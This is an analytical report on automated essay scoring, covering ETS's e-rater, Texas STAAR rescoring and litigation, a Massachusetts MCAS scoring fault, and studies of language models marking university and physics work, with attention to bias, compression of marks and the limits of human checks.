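ETS pointed out that e-rater did not work alone on important exams. According to ETS's website, as quoted by Perelman, a trained human marked each GRE essay before e-rater did. If the two scores were close, the candidate got the average. If not, a second person marked the essay and e-rater's score no longer counted. Andreas Oranje, an ETS vice president interviewed in Scott's *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (2020), called the engine "a check on the human reviewer". He said that a gap of more than 1.5 points on a six-point scale was too large, and that 5% or 10% of essays might need another reader, depending on the exam.

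This safeguard works well against large errors but less well against small ones. If a human gave an essay a 6 and e-rater gave it a 3, a second human would mark it and the 3 would be discarded. If e-rater gave the same essay a 5, the result would be 5.5, and nobody would check it. A concise writer could lose half a point this way on every essay. The safeguard also requires a human marker for each essay. Score It Now had none, and an engine now marks most essays in the Texas school tests by itself.

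As a further safeguard, ETS used automatic warnings, which it calls advisories, for essays that are off-topic, repetitive, unusually short or long, or oddly organised. On important exams these essays usually go to a human. Cahill and colleagues added a warning for BABEL essays. Their classifier, trained on e-rater's own features, separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 genuine ones without a mistake. On 434,656 essays from real exams, it raised fewer than 100 warnings, nearly all for essays that human markers had given the lowest score or found impossible to score.

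The new warning protects the exam from one kind of nonsense but doesn't help good writers. The older warnings might help an expert by accident, since a very short or unconventional essay could trigger one and be sent to a human. For online practice tests, where no human is available, Cahill and colleagues suggest giving an essay flagged as BABEL a score of 0. That is reasonable for pure nonsense, but applying the same rule to the older warnings would give some unusual but good essays a 0.

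ETS's researchers also argue that no real candidate is likely to write anything like a BABEL essay. Perelman agrees that nobody could use the program in an exam, and says it was only ever a research tool. He worries that coaching schools can teach parts of the method, such as padding and using memorised long words. Cahill and colleagues concede that an essay with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to detect than a BABEL essay.

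A milder version of the trick has worked in a real classroom. Scott describes a 12-year-old in Los Angeles whose first history assignment got 50 out of 100 from Edgenuity, an online learning program. His mother, a history teacher, worked out that the software was checking for keywords. He began to write a couple of sentences followed by a list of relevant words, such as "wealth, caravan, ship, India", and got perfect grades. Edgenuity's software was a different product from ETS's e-rater and apparently much cruder, so this is not evidence against e-rater. It does show that a student will write partial nonsense to get better grades.

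The argument about real candidates also does not apply to expert prose. Few people who take the GRE write like Chomsky, but many can write a short, clear essay, and some will choose to. ETS has since moved towards one of Perelman's conclusions. Discussing essays written with AI, it says that when software can easily improve such features of writing, "their role in automated scoring needs to be reconsidered". It sees the problem mainly in unsupervised writing, where candidates can use AI tools. Polished prose is weaker evidence of skill there than it was when e-rater's developers chose its features.

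### Groups that e-rater scored above or below human readers

In two studies published in 2012, which Perelman summarises, ETS compared e-rater's scores with human scores across groups of GRE candidates. Such comparisons can show whether an engine regularly underrates certain people, which tests on single famous texts cannot. On the issue essay, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China over half a point higher on average than human markers did, a gap of 0.6 of a standard deviation. African Americans, particularly men, got lower scores from e-rater than from human markers.

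ETS's researchers suggested that coaching might explain the Chinese result. Some schools had students memorise long passages, which human markers could recognise and mark down but e-rater would reward as grammatical and well structured. Perelman points to ETS's checker as another possible cause. It missed more than half of all article errors, which may have helped Mandarin speakers, but it was good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which are common in African American varieties of English. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

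The human markers may have been at fault, but Perelman cites one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on their scores. In a study of e-rater's classroom version, the software's scores accurately predicted students' course grades in every group except African Americans. ETS's website told GRE candidates that the scoring was mainly about critical thinking and analytical writing, rather than grammar and mechanics. By that standard, a low score caused by dialect is at least partly a false rejection, even if, as ETS could argue, standard verb forms are part of good writing. Averaging the software's score with a human score would halve such a gap.

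### GPT-4o and the missing top marks

In 2024 ETS researchers tested a different kind of grader, OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. They compared its scores with human scores on about 13,000 student essays written between 2015 and 2019. Humans gave an average score of 3.7, and GPT-4o gave 2.8 (General, 2024, *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading*). For Asian American students the averages were 4.3 and 3.2, a gap of 1.1 points compared with 0.9 for all students.

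The Hechinger Report, an education news site, noted that human markers gave 732 essays a 6, the top mark, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. GPT-4o therefore marked at least 729 of those 732 essays lower than people did. If it marked every essay too low by the same amount, ETS could correct the error by adding that amount to every mark. But if it gives a 4 both to essays that deserve a 6 and to some that deserve a 5, no such adjustment can separate them.

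The shortage of 6s may also explain part of the larger gap for Asian Americans, who were on average the strongest writers in the collection. A grader that takes the most points off the best essays will lower the strongest group's average most, even if race plays no part in its scoring. Comparing Asian American students with others who had the same human marks would show how much of the gap this explains.

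ETS has also used such models to write training essays for its scoring engines. An engine may misjudge a group because its training data includes too few essays by that group. For their 2026 report, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write extra essays in imitation of under-represented groups. The models were poor at identifying a writer's race from a sample, but adding the generated essays to the training data could reduce the gap between the engine's scores and human ones.

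## School essays rescored by people in Texas and Massachusetts

Texas gives its essay-scoring engine more power than ETS gave e-rater on the GRE. People read only a little over a quarter of the written answers in the state's school tests, and the engine's score is final for the rest unless somebody asks for a review. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. People raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 requests.

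In each of those 13,300 cases, a human reader thought an answer deserved a higher score. But the figures don't give the engine's error rate, because schools choose which answers to send in, the state never lowers a score on review, and people had given many of the original scores.

Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade (about age eight) into high school. The results also help determine an A-to-F grade for every school and district. A school with five failing grades in a row can trigger a state takeover of its district.

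### Which answers people read

Since 2023, Texas law has capped multiple-choice questions at 75% of a test's points, so students now have to write more. In 2024 they wrote about 15.8 million answers, which the state had to grade and report within 21 days, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The Texas Education Agency began using the automated scoring engine in December 2023. The agency estimates that grading everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15–20 million a year, or one to two dollars for each answer the engine now grades alone.

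The engine first scores every answer in English, while people score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests. The engine then sends at least 25% of the English answers to human scorers, who do not see its score and whose score becomes the final one. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains why people read some of that spring's 3.2 million essays.

| Reason for human scoring | Share of all essays |
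|---|---|
| Random check | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer or score, such as many words the engine had not met | 3.7% |
| Low confidence that the engine's score matches a human one | 16.5% |
| Total | 29.2% |

Answers were flagged if they scored in the lowest tenth for confidence. More than a tenth were flagged in all because the contractor, Cambium Assessment, retrained the engine on answers from that spring, and the old and new versions each flagged their own lowest tenth.

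The engine gives some essays a 0 without any person reading them, for example if an essay has eight words or fewer, or if at least 80% of it matches the reading passage or the instructions. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-grade essays got an automatic zero. Most of them probably deserved it, but the state removes these essays before it picks essays for the random check, so the check cannot show how many did not deserve a zero.

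An essay is worth up to 10 points. Each of two markers gives up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for language conventions, and the state adds their scores. When the engine scores alone, two statistical models replace the human markers. An essay that gets 0 for ideas automatically gets 0 for conventions, so a student can lose all 10 points if the essay's organisation is judged harshly.

### Who asks for a rescore

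A parent or a school district can ask for a rescore, which a person always carries out. The score can go up or stay the same. If it stays the same, the request costs $50.

Dallas used this process early and on a large scale. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the district submitted more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43% gained points. In 2025 it submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% gained points. Dallas's 2024 figure exceeds the 2,758 requests that Menchaca gives for the whole state that spring, so the two counts must cover different things. At $50 for each unchanged score, the 2025 requests would have cost Dallas about $176,000.

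Other districts followed with their own requests. Alpine, a district of about 900 students in West Texas, sent in 79 tests, and the scores on roughly 37% of them rose. Arlington submitted 4,370 rescoring requests in 2025, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that such requests had been rare, and that superintendents learned about them from one another and from the news.

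A few points can change which classes a student takes. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 of their own on a rescore. A student with the same original score in a district that does not appeal would probably have kept that score.

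CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six Arlington schools rose by a letter grade after the district challenged its writing scores, and that 38 others gained points.

### What a correction rate can prove

The appeal rate is the share of scores that someone asks to have reviewed, and the correction rate is the share of reviewed scores that change. In spring 2026 the correction rate was about 21%. Rescoring would change about that share of reviewed scores even if the engine were as good as a human marker, so the rate doesn't show that the engine gets one answer in five wrong.

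The random check from spring 2024 shows why. It compared the engine's marks with human marks on a random set of essays. On the scale that students see, up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions, the two marks were identical for only 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the grade and the trait. The engine's averages were close to the human ones, so it must have marked too high about as often as too low. A person who reread a random batch of essays would have raised about 20–25% of these marks and lowered about as many. Under the appeal rules, only the raised marks would be seen, and they would count as corrections.

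Human marking has the same problem. In the same sample, two people who scored an essay separately gave it the same mark for a trait only about 60–74% of the time. If people had marked every essay in Texas, a second reading would still have raised thousands of scores.

Schools choose which scores to appeal, which should raise the correction rate further. When Alpine's superintendent complained, the agency replied that districts usually appeal only when a higher score is reasonably likely. The yearly figures fit this. By late July 2025, the state had raised about 28% of the scores sent in that year, with some reviews still to come. In 2026 schools sent in three times as many requests, but the number of corrections only doubled. Roughly 7,000 of the 43,000 or so extra requests led to corrections, or about one in six. Schools had apparently sent their most promising cases first, although the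 comparison is loose because the two years had different tests and students.

One in six is less than a random batch of essays should produce. Many of the requests may have been for short answers, on which the engine and people agree much more often. Rescorers may also be reluctant to change an existing mark.

The state's favourite figure can instead understate scoring errors. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, reports that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026 and that fewer than 0.5% of their written answers changed score. But if each test still had three written answers, as in 2024, schools appealed fewer than 1% of them. The 0.5% is an upper limit on errors only if every answer that nobody appealed had the right score. A school may leave a bad score alone because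 it cannot afford the fee, because nobody compared the essay with the score, or because one more point would make no difference to the student.

The appeals show that a human reader thought the student should have had more points on at least 13,300 answers in 2026. The random check is a much better guide to how often the engine and people disagree, because it does not depend on who complains and it counts differences in both directions.

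### The third-grade scores

The third-grade results from 2025 are hard to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% of them received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by 4 points or more on the 10-point scale. Based on the district's totals, about 30% of the tests it sent in from other grades were corrected. "What happened in third grade?" asked Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools sent in.

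Some of this could be because the district chose well which tests to have rescored. In the 2024 random check, the engine and the human markers were at least 2 points apart on about 7% of third-grade marks for each trait. Texas has over 350,000 third-graders, so even in a normal year around 25,000 essays would have a gap that large, and the engine would have marked about half of them too low. Teachers who knew their students' work could have found several hundred of these. But the same district also chose tests from its other grades, and had far less success with them.

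The cause is therefore more likely to be something particular to third grade. Third-graders write the shortest essays and had the highest share of automatic zeros in 2024, so a rule that assigns those zeros could be rejecting real attempts. Human scorers may also have applied the third-grade rubric more strictly in the first round than in the second. The Dallas Morning News does not report how many of these tests the engine had scored, which would help to distinguish between these explanations. The state could settle the question by having people rescore a random sample of a few hundred third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros.

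### Did computers or people make the mistakes?

According to Menchaca, computers had given 58% of the scores that the state raised in 2026, and people had given the other 42%. At first sight, this suggests that people scored less accurately, because they score only about 25% of all answers, and so their scores were about twice as likely to be raised as the computers' scores.

However, the two groups of answers are very different. More than two thirds of the essays that people scored in spring 2024 were sent to them because the engine had flagged the essays as unusual or hard to score. The Texas Education Agency says the low-confidence answers often fall on the border between two marks. A second reader will disagree with the first more often on answers like these, whether the first was a person or the engine, so comparing the two groups' rates of disagreement directly is misleading.

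The schools' choices also affect the comparison. To compare the two fairly, we would need to know how many of the 64,489 requests concerned engine scores, which the published totals don't include. The table shows how much the comparison depends on this number.

| Share of requests about engine scores | Engine scores that went up | Human scores that went up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 43% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
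| 40% | 30% | 14% |

All three rows fit the published numbers, yet people look far less accurate than the engine in the first row and far more accurate in the last. Even if we knew the true share, the comparison would cover only cases that schools had picked, perhaps because they distrusted the engine or because a 0 stood out.

The agency has cited the human corrections in its defence, telling Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, that discrepancies occur with both human and machine scores and reflect "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". This is a reasonable reply to anyone who blames the engine for every change. Rinehart accepted that scores vary but said the state treats them as definitive when it rates schools, an objection that applies equally to human scores.

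### The superintendents' lawsuit

Superintendents first became suspicious of the engine because of the number of zeros. In 2024 Elizalde told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on the grade, were getting zeros on the open-ended questions. The engine scored its first round in December 2023, and the agency had other explanations for the zeros in that round, including that many of those students were retaking the test.

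The random check from spring 2024 supports the agency on this point. The engine's average mark for ideas was higher than the human average in seven of the eight grades. For conventions, it was higher in four and lower in four. If the engine had given zeros to many essays that people would have marked well, its averages should have been lower. However, the check leaves out the automatic zeros, so it cannot rule out a problem with those.

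In August 2024 five districts sued the education commissioner, Mike Morath, to stop the release of that year's school ratings, and 28 more joined them. They argued that he had no authority to publish ratings based on unreliable scores. Their witnesses were school administrators, who described unexpected results and said how often their rescoring requests had succeeded.

The state called testing experts. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on the committee that advises Texas on its tests, testified that automated scoring "does better than what you would have gotten" from one more human reader. He also said that all the evidence the committee had reviewed pointed to a real decline in achievement rather than to the scoring.

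The agency's figures largely support Ho's claim about a second reader. One of the engine's two models matched a human marker more often than the human markers matched each other, for both traits in all eight grades. The other did so in about half of these comparisons. The test slightly favored the engine, because about a sixth of the sampled essays had also been used to retrain and check it. Matching other markers counts as accuracy only if the markers share no bias, as with Uto's estimate of how well a perfect grader could do.

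On 3 July 2025 the court ruled for the state. The districts had brought no expert to contradict Ho and the state's other witnesses, so in law they had no evidence that the scoring was unreliable. The judges gave little weight to the successful appeals. They wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" They added that some strange patterns will turn up by chance among more than 100 million answers to STAAR questions.

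The court is right about small changes. If the engine gives an essay 5 and a person gives it 6, a third reader might well also give it 5. A rise of 4 points out of 10 is much harder to attribute to taste, especially when more than a third of a batch rises that much. The state's own rules also weaken the argument, because Texas judges the engine by how well it matches human scores and replaces its score with the human one whenever it has both. By that standard, the human rescore is correct. Several readers who knew neither earlier score could give better evidence than either side had.

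The ruling did not settle whether the scoring was accurate. The districts had asked for the state's records of rescoring requests and other data, and a dissenting judge would have allowed a limited search for evidence. The majority thought this would mean searching through millions of scores. It called the reliability of automated scoring "an important and highly technical issue", but said the outcome did not depend on it, because the law left that decision to the state's expert committee.

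### Rescoring near the cut-offs

Since the December 2025 tests, Texas has rescored a student's essay without a request if the student's total on the reading test is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). These students no longer depend on their district's willingness to risk the $50.

Under the rule, essays get a second reading when one more point would help the student most. That does nothing for a student who is several points below the cut-off because a strong essay got a 0, which is a worse mistake. The rule also applies only to students just below a cut-off. If these scores cannot fall either, more students will reach each level even if the second reader is no more accurate than the first, because students just below the cut-off get a second chance and students just above it run no risk. Schools evidently did not think the rule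 was enough, since they tripled their rescoring requests the following spring.

Another large correction came in September 2026. The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students got extra credit on the reading tests after experts reviewed questions that ask for a typed number, word or phrase. A student who typed "ferst" for "first" might now get the point. The extra credit raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency said the engine had scored none of these answers. These were still false rejections, but they came from fixed rules about which answers to accept, so they should be counted separately from the 13,300 corrections to longer answers.

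### A zero for a good essay in Massachusetts

In July 2025 an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, thought that some students' scores did not match their essays. The state had sent out preliminary results from its school tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), so that districts could report problems. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

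The district told the state, and the state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated. About 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays had the wrong score, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Cognia had them rescored, and the state said the problem was resolved by early August.

Lowell's complaint led to far more corrections than any single request in Texas could have, because an appeal in Texas leads to a second look at only one student's work. In Massachusetts, Cognia looked for a common cause and found other essays with the same problem. Most of them presumably belonged to students whose teachers hadn't noticed anything wrong.

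### Why the 10% check raised no alarm

In Massachusetts, a scoring engine gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people give 10% of them a "read-behind" score, according to the state Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. A spokesperson told Boston.com that the purpose is to compare the scores and look for discrepancies.

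A teacher found the problem, even though that 10%, if it was a random sample, should have included about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. The chance of a random sample that size missing all of them is practically zero.

The most likely explanation is that the sample was not random. Rhode Island uses the same tests under licence, and the contractors score the two states' answers together. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), which Cognia helped to write, describes the 10% differently, as the essays on which the engine had the lowest confidence. People read those essays, and their scores became the final ones. This design produced no pairs of human and machine scores to compare. If Massachusetts essays were handled the same way, the human scoring sent difficult essays to better markers but could not check the engine's scores on the other 90%. The two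 descriptions cannot both be true of the same essays, though Massachusetts may have run a separate check that Cognia's account leaves out.

Sending low-confidence essays to people is sensible, but it can easily miss a technical fault. If only the first line of an essay reached the engine, the engine would predict with high confidence that a person would give that line a 0, so the essay would not be sent to a person. This example is hypothetical, because the state has not disclosed what went wrong.

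Even a truly random 10% sample might not have revealed the fault, depending on what the contractors did with the results. The sample would have contained about 75,000 essays, of which 140, or 0.2%, had wrong scores. If each score were 3 points too low, the engine's average would have fallen by less than 0.01 of a point. Its agreement with human markers would hardly have changed either, because the two already differ on many thousands of ordinary essays. Somebody would have had to check the largest gaps between engine and human scores one by one to notice the fault. A rule requiring a supervisor to read every essay with a gap of 4 points or more would have caught the Lowell essay, if it was in the sample.

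With such a rule, the sample could be quite small. A random sample of 1,600 essays would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong scores. Rereading a random sample can show that a fault exists and roughly how common it is, but it doesn't identify every affected student. In this case, even the 10% sample would have missed about 1,260 of them. To find them all, someone has to trace the cause, as Cognia did after the complaint.

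The engine had to pass tests before it went into use, but they could not have caught the fault. The contractors compared its scores with human ones on about 300 essays per question, and it did well. Those essays came from an earlier trial, though, and the state called the fault a "temporary technical issue", which suggests that it appeared only during live scoring.

The state has released little beyond that phrase, the number of essays and the date of the repair. In its statements to Boston.com, it did not explain which part of the system failed, whether all 1,400 scores were too low, or how Cognia decided which essays were affected. The last point matters most, because the total of 1,400 is only as reliable as the search that produced it. The state also said the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, which is puzzling because 1,400 essays across 145 districts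 comes to nearly ten each.

Crocker-Roberge thought having people score only 10% of essays might not be enough for tests with such high stakes. More human scoring would help, but the choice of essays matters at least as much. If people score only the tenth in which the engine has the least confidence, nobody checks its most confident mistakes. In grade 10, Massachusetts already has both a person and the engine score every essay, so a disagreement as large as 0 versus 6 would be easy to spot. The problem will soon disappear for the youngest students, because the state plans to drop essays from the tests for grades 3 to 5 from 2027, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *MCAS Grades 3–8 English Language Arts (ELA) Assessment Anticipated New Test Designs*.

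## Frontier language models marking university essays

A university module may have only a few dozen essays, too few to train an engine like those in Texas and Massachusetts, so AI judges are more practical there. OPRAISE, the Cambridge-led project on marking psychology essays, published its results in May 2026. The project had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 essays that 125 students at the three universities wrote for 87 assignments between 2022 and 2025.

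Each essay already had a mark out of 100 from the university's usual marking and moderation. British universities group these marks into bands: 70 and above is normally a First, 60–69 an upper second, 50–59 a lower second and 40–49 a third. The table shows how well a weighted average of the three models matched the human marks.

| University | Essays | Same band | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
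|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The QWK at Cambridge was close to what the researchers would expect between two human markers, but lower at the other two universities. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the differences, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. That could explain the band figures, because a middling mark is often right when nearly everyone gets a middling grade. But it doesn't explain the rank correlations, which a narrow range normally lowers. The type of work may matter more, since all the Cambridge essays were written in exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework.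 Nottingham had both, so comparing the two kinds there would be a useful check.

At all three universities, the models undervalued the strongest essays and overvalued the weakest. On average, every model gave several points less to an essay that a person had marked 75, and several points more to an essay marked 50. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, warned that marking by AI "underestimates brilliance".

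### How much of the gap is the model's fault

Part of this gap would appear with any second marker, human or not. Marks contain some luck, and an essay with a very high mark is more likely to have had good luck than bad. That luck doesn't carry over to a second marker, so the new mark will on average be closer to the middle, an effect called regression to the mean.

Compression toward the middle is a separate effect, in which the grader's marks are less spread out than the true marks. OPRAISE measured it with a score that equals 1 when a model's marks are as spread out as the human marks. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini on the Cambridge essays to 0.82 for Claude on the Nottingham essays.

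The two effects combine in a simple formula. If a grader has the same average as the first marker, then the average mark it gives to essays with a particular first mark is:

average + correlation × ratio of spreads × (first mark − average)

Suppose the average mark is 62 and the first marker gave some essays 75, which is 13 points above average. A second human marker whose marks have the same spread and correlate with the first marker's at 0.6 will give these essays 62 + 0.6 × 13 = 69.8 on average.

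Another model's marks might also correlate with the first marker's at 0.6, but with each mark chosen to minimise the average squared error. This model's evidence about each essay is only partly reliable, so it should move only part of the way from the average. Its error is smallest when the spread of its marks is 0.6 times the spread of the first marker's, a ratio equal to the correlation. The model will therefore give the essays 62 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 13, or about 66.7.

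The model's mark is 8.3 points below the first marker's. A second human's mark would also be 5.2 points lower, so compression accounts for only the remaining 3.1 points.

Some narrowing is even desirable, because Uto's perfect grader leaves out the markers' random errors. If two human markers correlate at 0.6, the perfect grader's marks would be about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) times as spread out as one human's, and it would also give our essays 69.8 on average. By that standard, Claude's ratio of 0.82 at Nottingham does not indicate a fault, but Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge is hard to justify. The true correlation between human markers at those universities may differ from 0.6.

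Compression does harm when grades have a fixed boundary. If human marks have an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 8, about 16% of essays get a First (70 or more). With the same average, the cautious model would give Firsts to only about 5%, because its marks have a standard deviation of 4.8. A second human marker would also give Firsts to about 16%, though partly to different essays.

The study shows that the models' marks were bunched together, but it can't show how much of the shortfall on an essay marked 75 is due to the model, because each essay had only one official mark. To find out, the universities would need to have the same essays marked again by people who hadn't seen the first mark, and compare the new marks with the models'.

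It is also unclear why the models bunch their marks. The calculation above shows what a cautious predictor would do, but nobody trained Claude or Gemini to minimise squared error on psychology essays, so they may bunch marks for a different reason. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions, some of which explicitly told the model to correct for its bias, but the bunching remained even with the best version for each model.

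### Stretching the marks back out

If a model puts essays in the right order, a university could stretch its marks until they are as spread out as human ones. In the example, this would raise the average for the essays marked 75 from 66.7 to 69.8. But stretching also enlarges the model's errors. With a standard deviation of 8, its typical error (the root mean square) would rise from 6.4 to 7.2 points. A developer whose product is judged on average error therefore has a reason to leave the marks bunched, even though this is worse for the best students.

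Rangel and Davalos (2026, *Close in Order, Off in Scale*) tried a correction of this kind on 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which human markers had scored from 1 to 6. All 18 models tested were open-weight, meaning a school can run them on its own computers, and all gave scores that were less spread out than the human ones. The typical model's scores were 62% as spread out, and essays that people had given a 6 got an average of 4.0.

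The researchers then used 100 human-marked essays to work out where each score should begin on the models' scale. With this correction, the average of the three best models reached a QWK of 0.62 on the remaining essays, barely above the best single model's 0.60 without it. When they added essay length to the calculation, QWK rose to 0.76, about the same as between two human markers. Length alone gave 0.69, higher than any of the 18 models.

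Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, rather than capacity, limits these models. Their figures support this only in part, since most of the improvement came from adding length and little from moving the boundaries. Rewarding length is also a doubtful remedy. It improves agreement with the human markers because they gave longer essays higher scores, but it would penalise a short, excellent essay, as the feature-based engines could.

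Newer models may need less correction. On 50 of the same essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.73 without any correction, close to the agreement between people. Both are more recent than the models that marked the psychology essays. This is encouraging for ordinary essays, though with such a small sample the true figure for Fable could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. A typical batch of 50 from this collection would contain only three or four essays that people had given a 5 or 6, too few to learn much about how well the models mark outstanding work.

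### Why agreement among the models proves little

The three models in the British study agreed closely with one another: their intraclass correlation was 0.91. This statistic measures how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the essays rather than between the markers.

Agreement between the models doesn't show that the marks were right, and neither does each model's consistency with itself. Three programs that gave marks only for word count would have an intraclass correlation of 1. Agreement is good evidence when markers make mistakes independently, because they are then unlikely to make the same ones. Language models learn from much of the same text and go through similar later training, so they may well share mistakes.

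The models seem to share something that the human markers don't. Suppose again that two humans would correlate at 0.6, and that each model correlates with the human marks at 0.6. If the models had nothing in common except what they had picked up about an essay's true quality, they would also correlate with one another at about 0.6. In the study, however, the QWK between any two models was above 0.74. The extra agreement could come from a shared bias or from recognizing some merit that human markers overlook, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

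The three models agree so closely that averaging their marks won't help much. If their intraclass correlation of 0.91 describes the reliability of their average, the correlation between any two models would be about 0.77, and averaging all three would raise the correlation with the human marks only from 0.60 to about 0.65. On the school essays, Rangel and Davalos found that the median score of their three best models agreed with people slightly less well than the best model did alone.

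The agreement was less impressive on degree bands, where all three models chose the same band for only 56% of essays. OPRAISE also reports that at least two of the three agreed in over 99% of cases, but this was almost guaranteed because nearly all the disagreements involved two neighbouring bands. When three models choose between two bands, at least two must choose the same one.

In the study, the models' marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and use of connecting words, while human marks had almost no relationship with any of these. The effects were mostly small. The strongest, for range of vocabulary, was small to medium and came more from Claude and Gemini than from GPT. A student who writes plainly could therefore lose a few marks from all three models for the same reason.

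Rangel and Davalos found the opposite for length. In their collection, essay length had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores but only 0.42 with the models' scores, so the models marked the longest essays too low. The models responded to length about equally whatever the essay question was, while the human markers' response varied a lot between questions. University markers may care less about length than school markers do, because most of their students can already write at length. If so, the models' moderate preference for long essays could explain both findings, since it would be stronger than university markers' preference and weaker than school markers'.

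Among the 18 open-weight models, those that agreed most with the other models also tended to agree most with people, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A model that disagrees with all the others is therefore probably a poor marker. But even when several good models agree, they may all be making the same error.

### ChatGPT's generous averages

A model can also be too generous or too harsh overall. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays at a British university. The researchers, from Cardiff, Melbourne and Sheffield Hallam, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant the same rubric of seven criteria that the human markers had used. They tested four set-ups:

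- a new chat for each essay, with only the rubric
- one long chat for all the essays, with only the rubric
- the rubric plus examples of human marks
- the rubric plus examples of human marks and feedback

The human average was 66.1. ChatGPT's average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and set-up, by up to 7.3 points, though one of these differences was not statistically significant. In the eighth, it was 3.6 points lower.

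That lower average and the 7.3-point excess both came from GPT-5.1 marking the same essays with the same rubric. It marked low when each essay had its own chat and high when all the essays went into one long chat. The difference of about 11 points is more than a degree band. The researchers suspect the model recalibrated itself as the chat went on, but they didn't test whether marks drifted upwards from one essay to the next.

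The averages also hide large disagreements over individual essays, with ChatGPT's marks ranging from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. ChatGPT's mark rose by only 0.04 of a point on average for every extra point in the human mark, so it would typically give about 66 to an essay that a person had marked 50 and about 67 to one marked 80.

Compression alone can't produce a line this flat. In the formula above, the slope of 0.04 is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of spreads. If ChatGPT's marks were half as spread out as the human ones, the correlation would be only about 0.08, so stretching the marks would mostly enlarge errors. Kay and colleagues nevertheless think the models may broadly recognise better and weaker essays. A slope of 0.04 gives little support to that view, although their statistical model may have absorbed part of the relationship.

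In Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), giving the models examples of human marks helped only a little. The researchers suggest that the rubric was partly to blame, because it separated the top marks with words like "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers learn to apply but a model has to interpret without that experience. They also acknowledge that a single academic marked each essay, so some of the disagreement must be human error. The paper's conclusion is too broad for a study of 50 essays and two older models.

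Of the 18 open-weight models, 12 gave lower marks than the human average, so AI is not always a generous marker. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which audits AI judges using methods long applied to human markers, points out more generally that markers who agree equally well with a standard can still differ in severity. A university with a fixed pass mark would need to check the severity of the exact model and set-up it uses.

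### Physics answers, plots and essays

Models mark some kinds of work much better than others. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human markers at Durham University. The table gives the range of rank correlations between individual models and people when the models had no mark scheme or model answer.

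| Type of work | Amount | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 answers | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 answers | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Scientific plots | 1,400 plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays | 55 scripts of five essays | −0.01 to 0.15 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the exam and textbook questions, so those results may not carry over to students. Only three of the models could mark the plots, and their input also included the notebook that led up to each plot.

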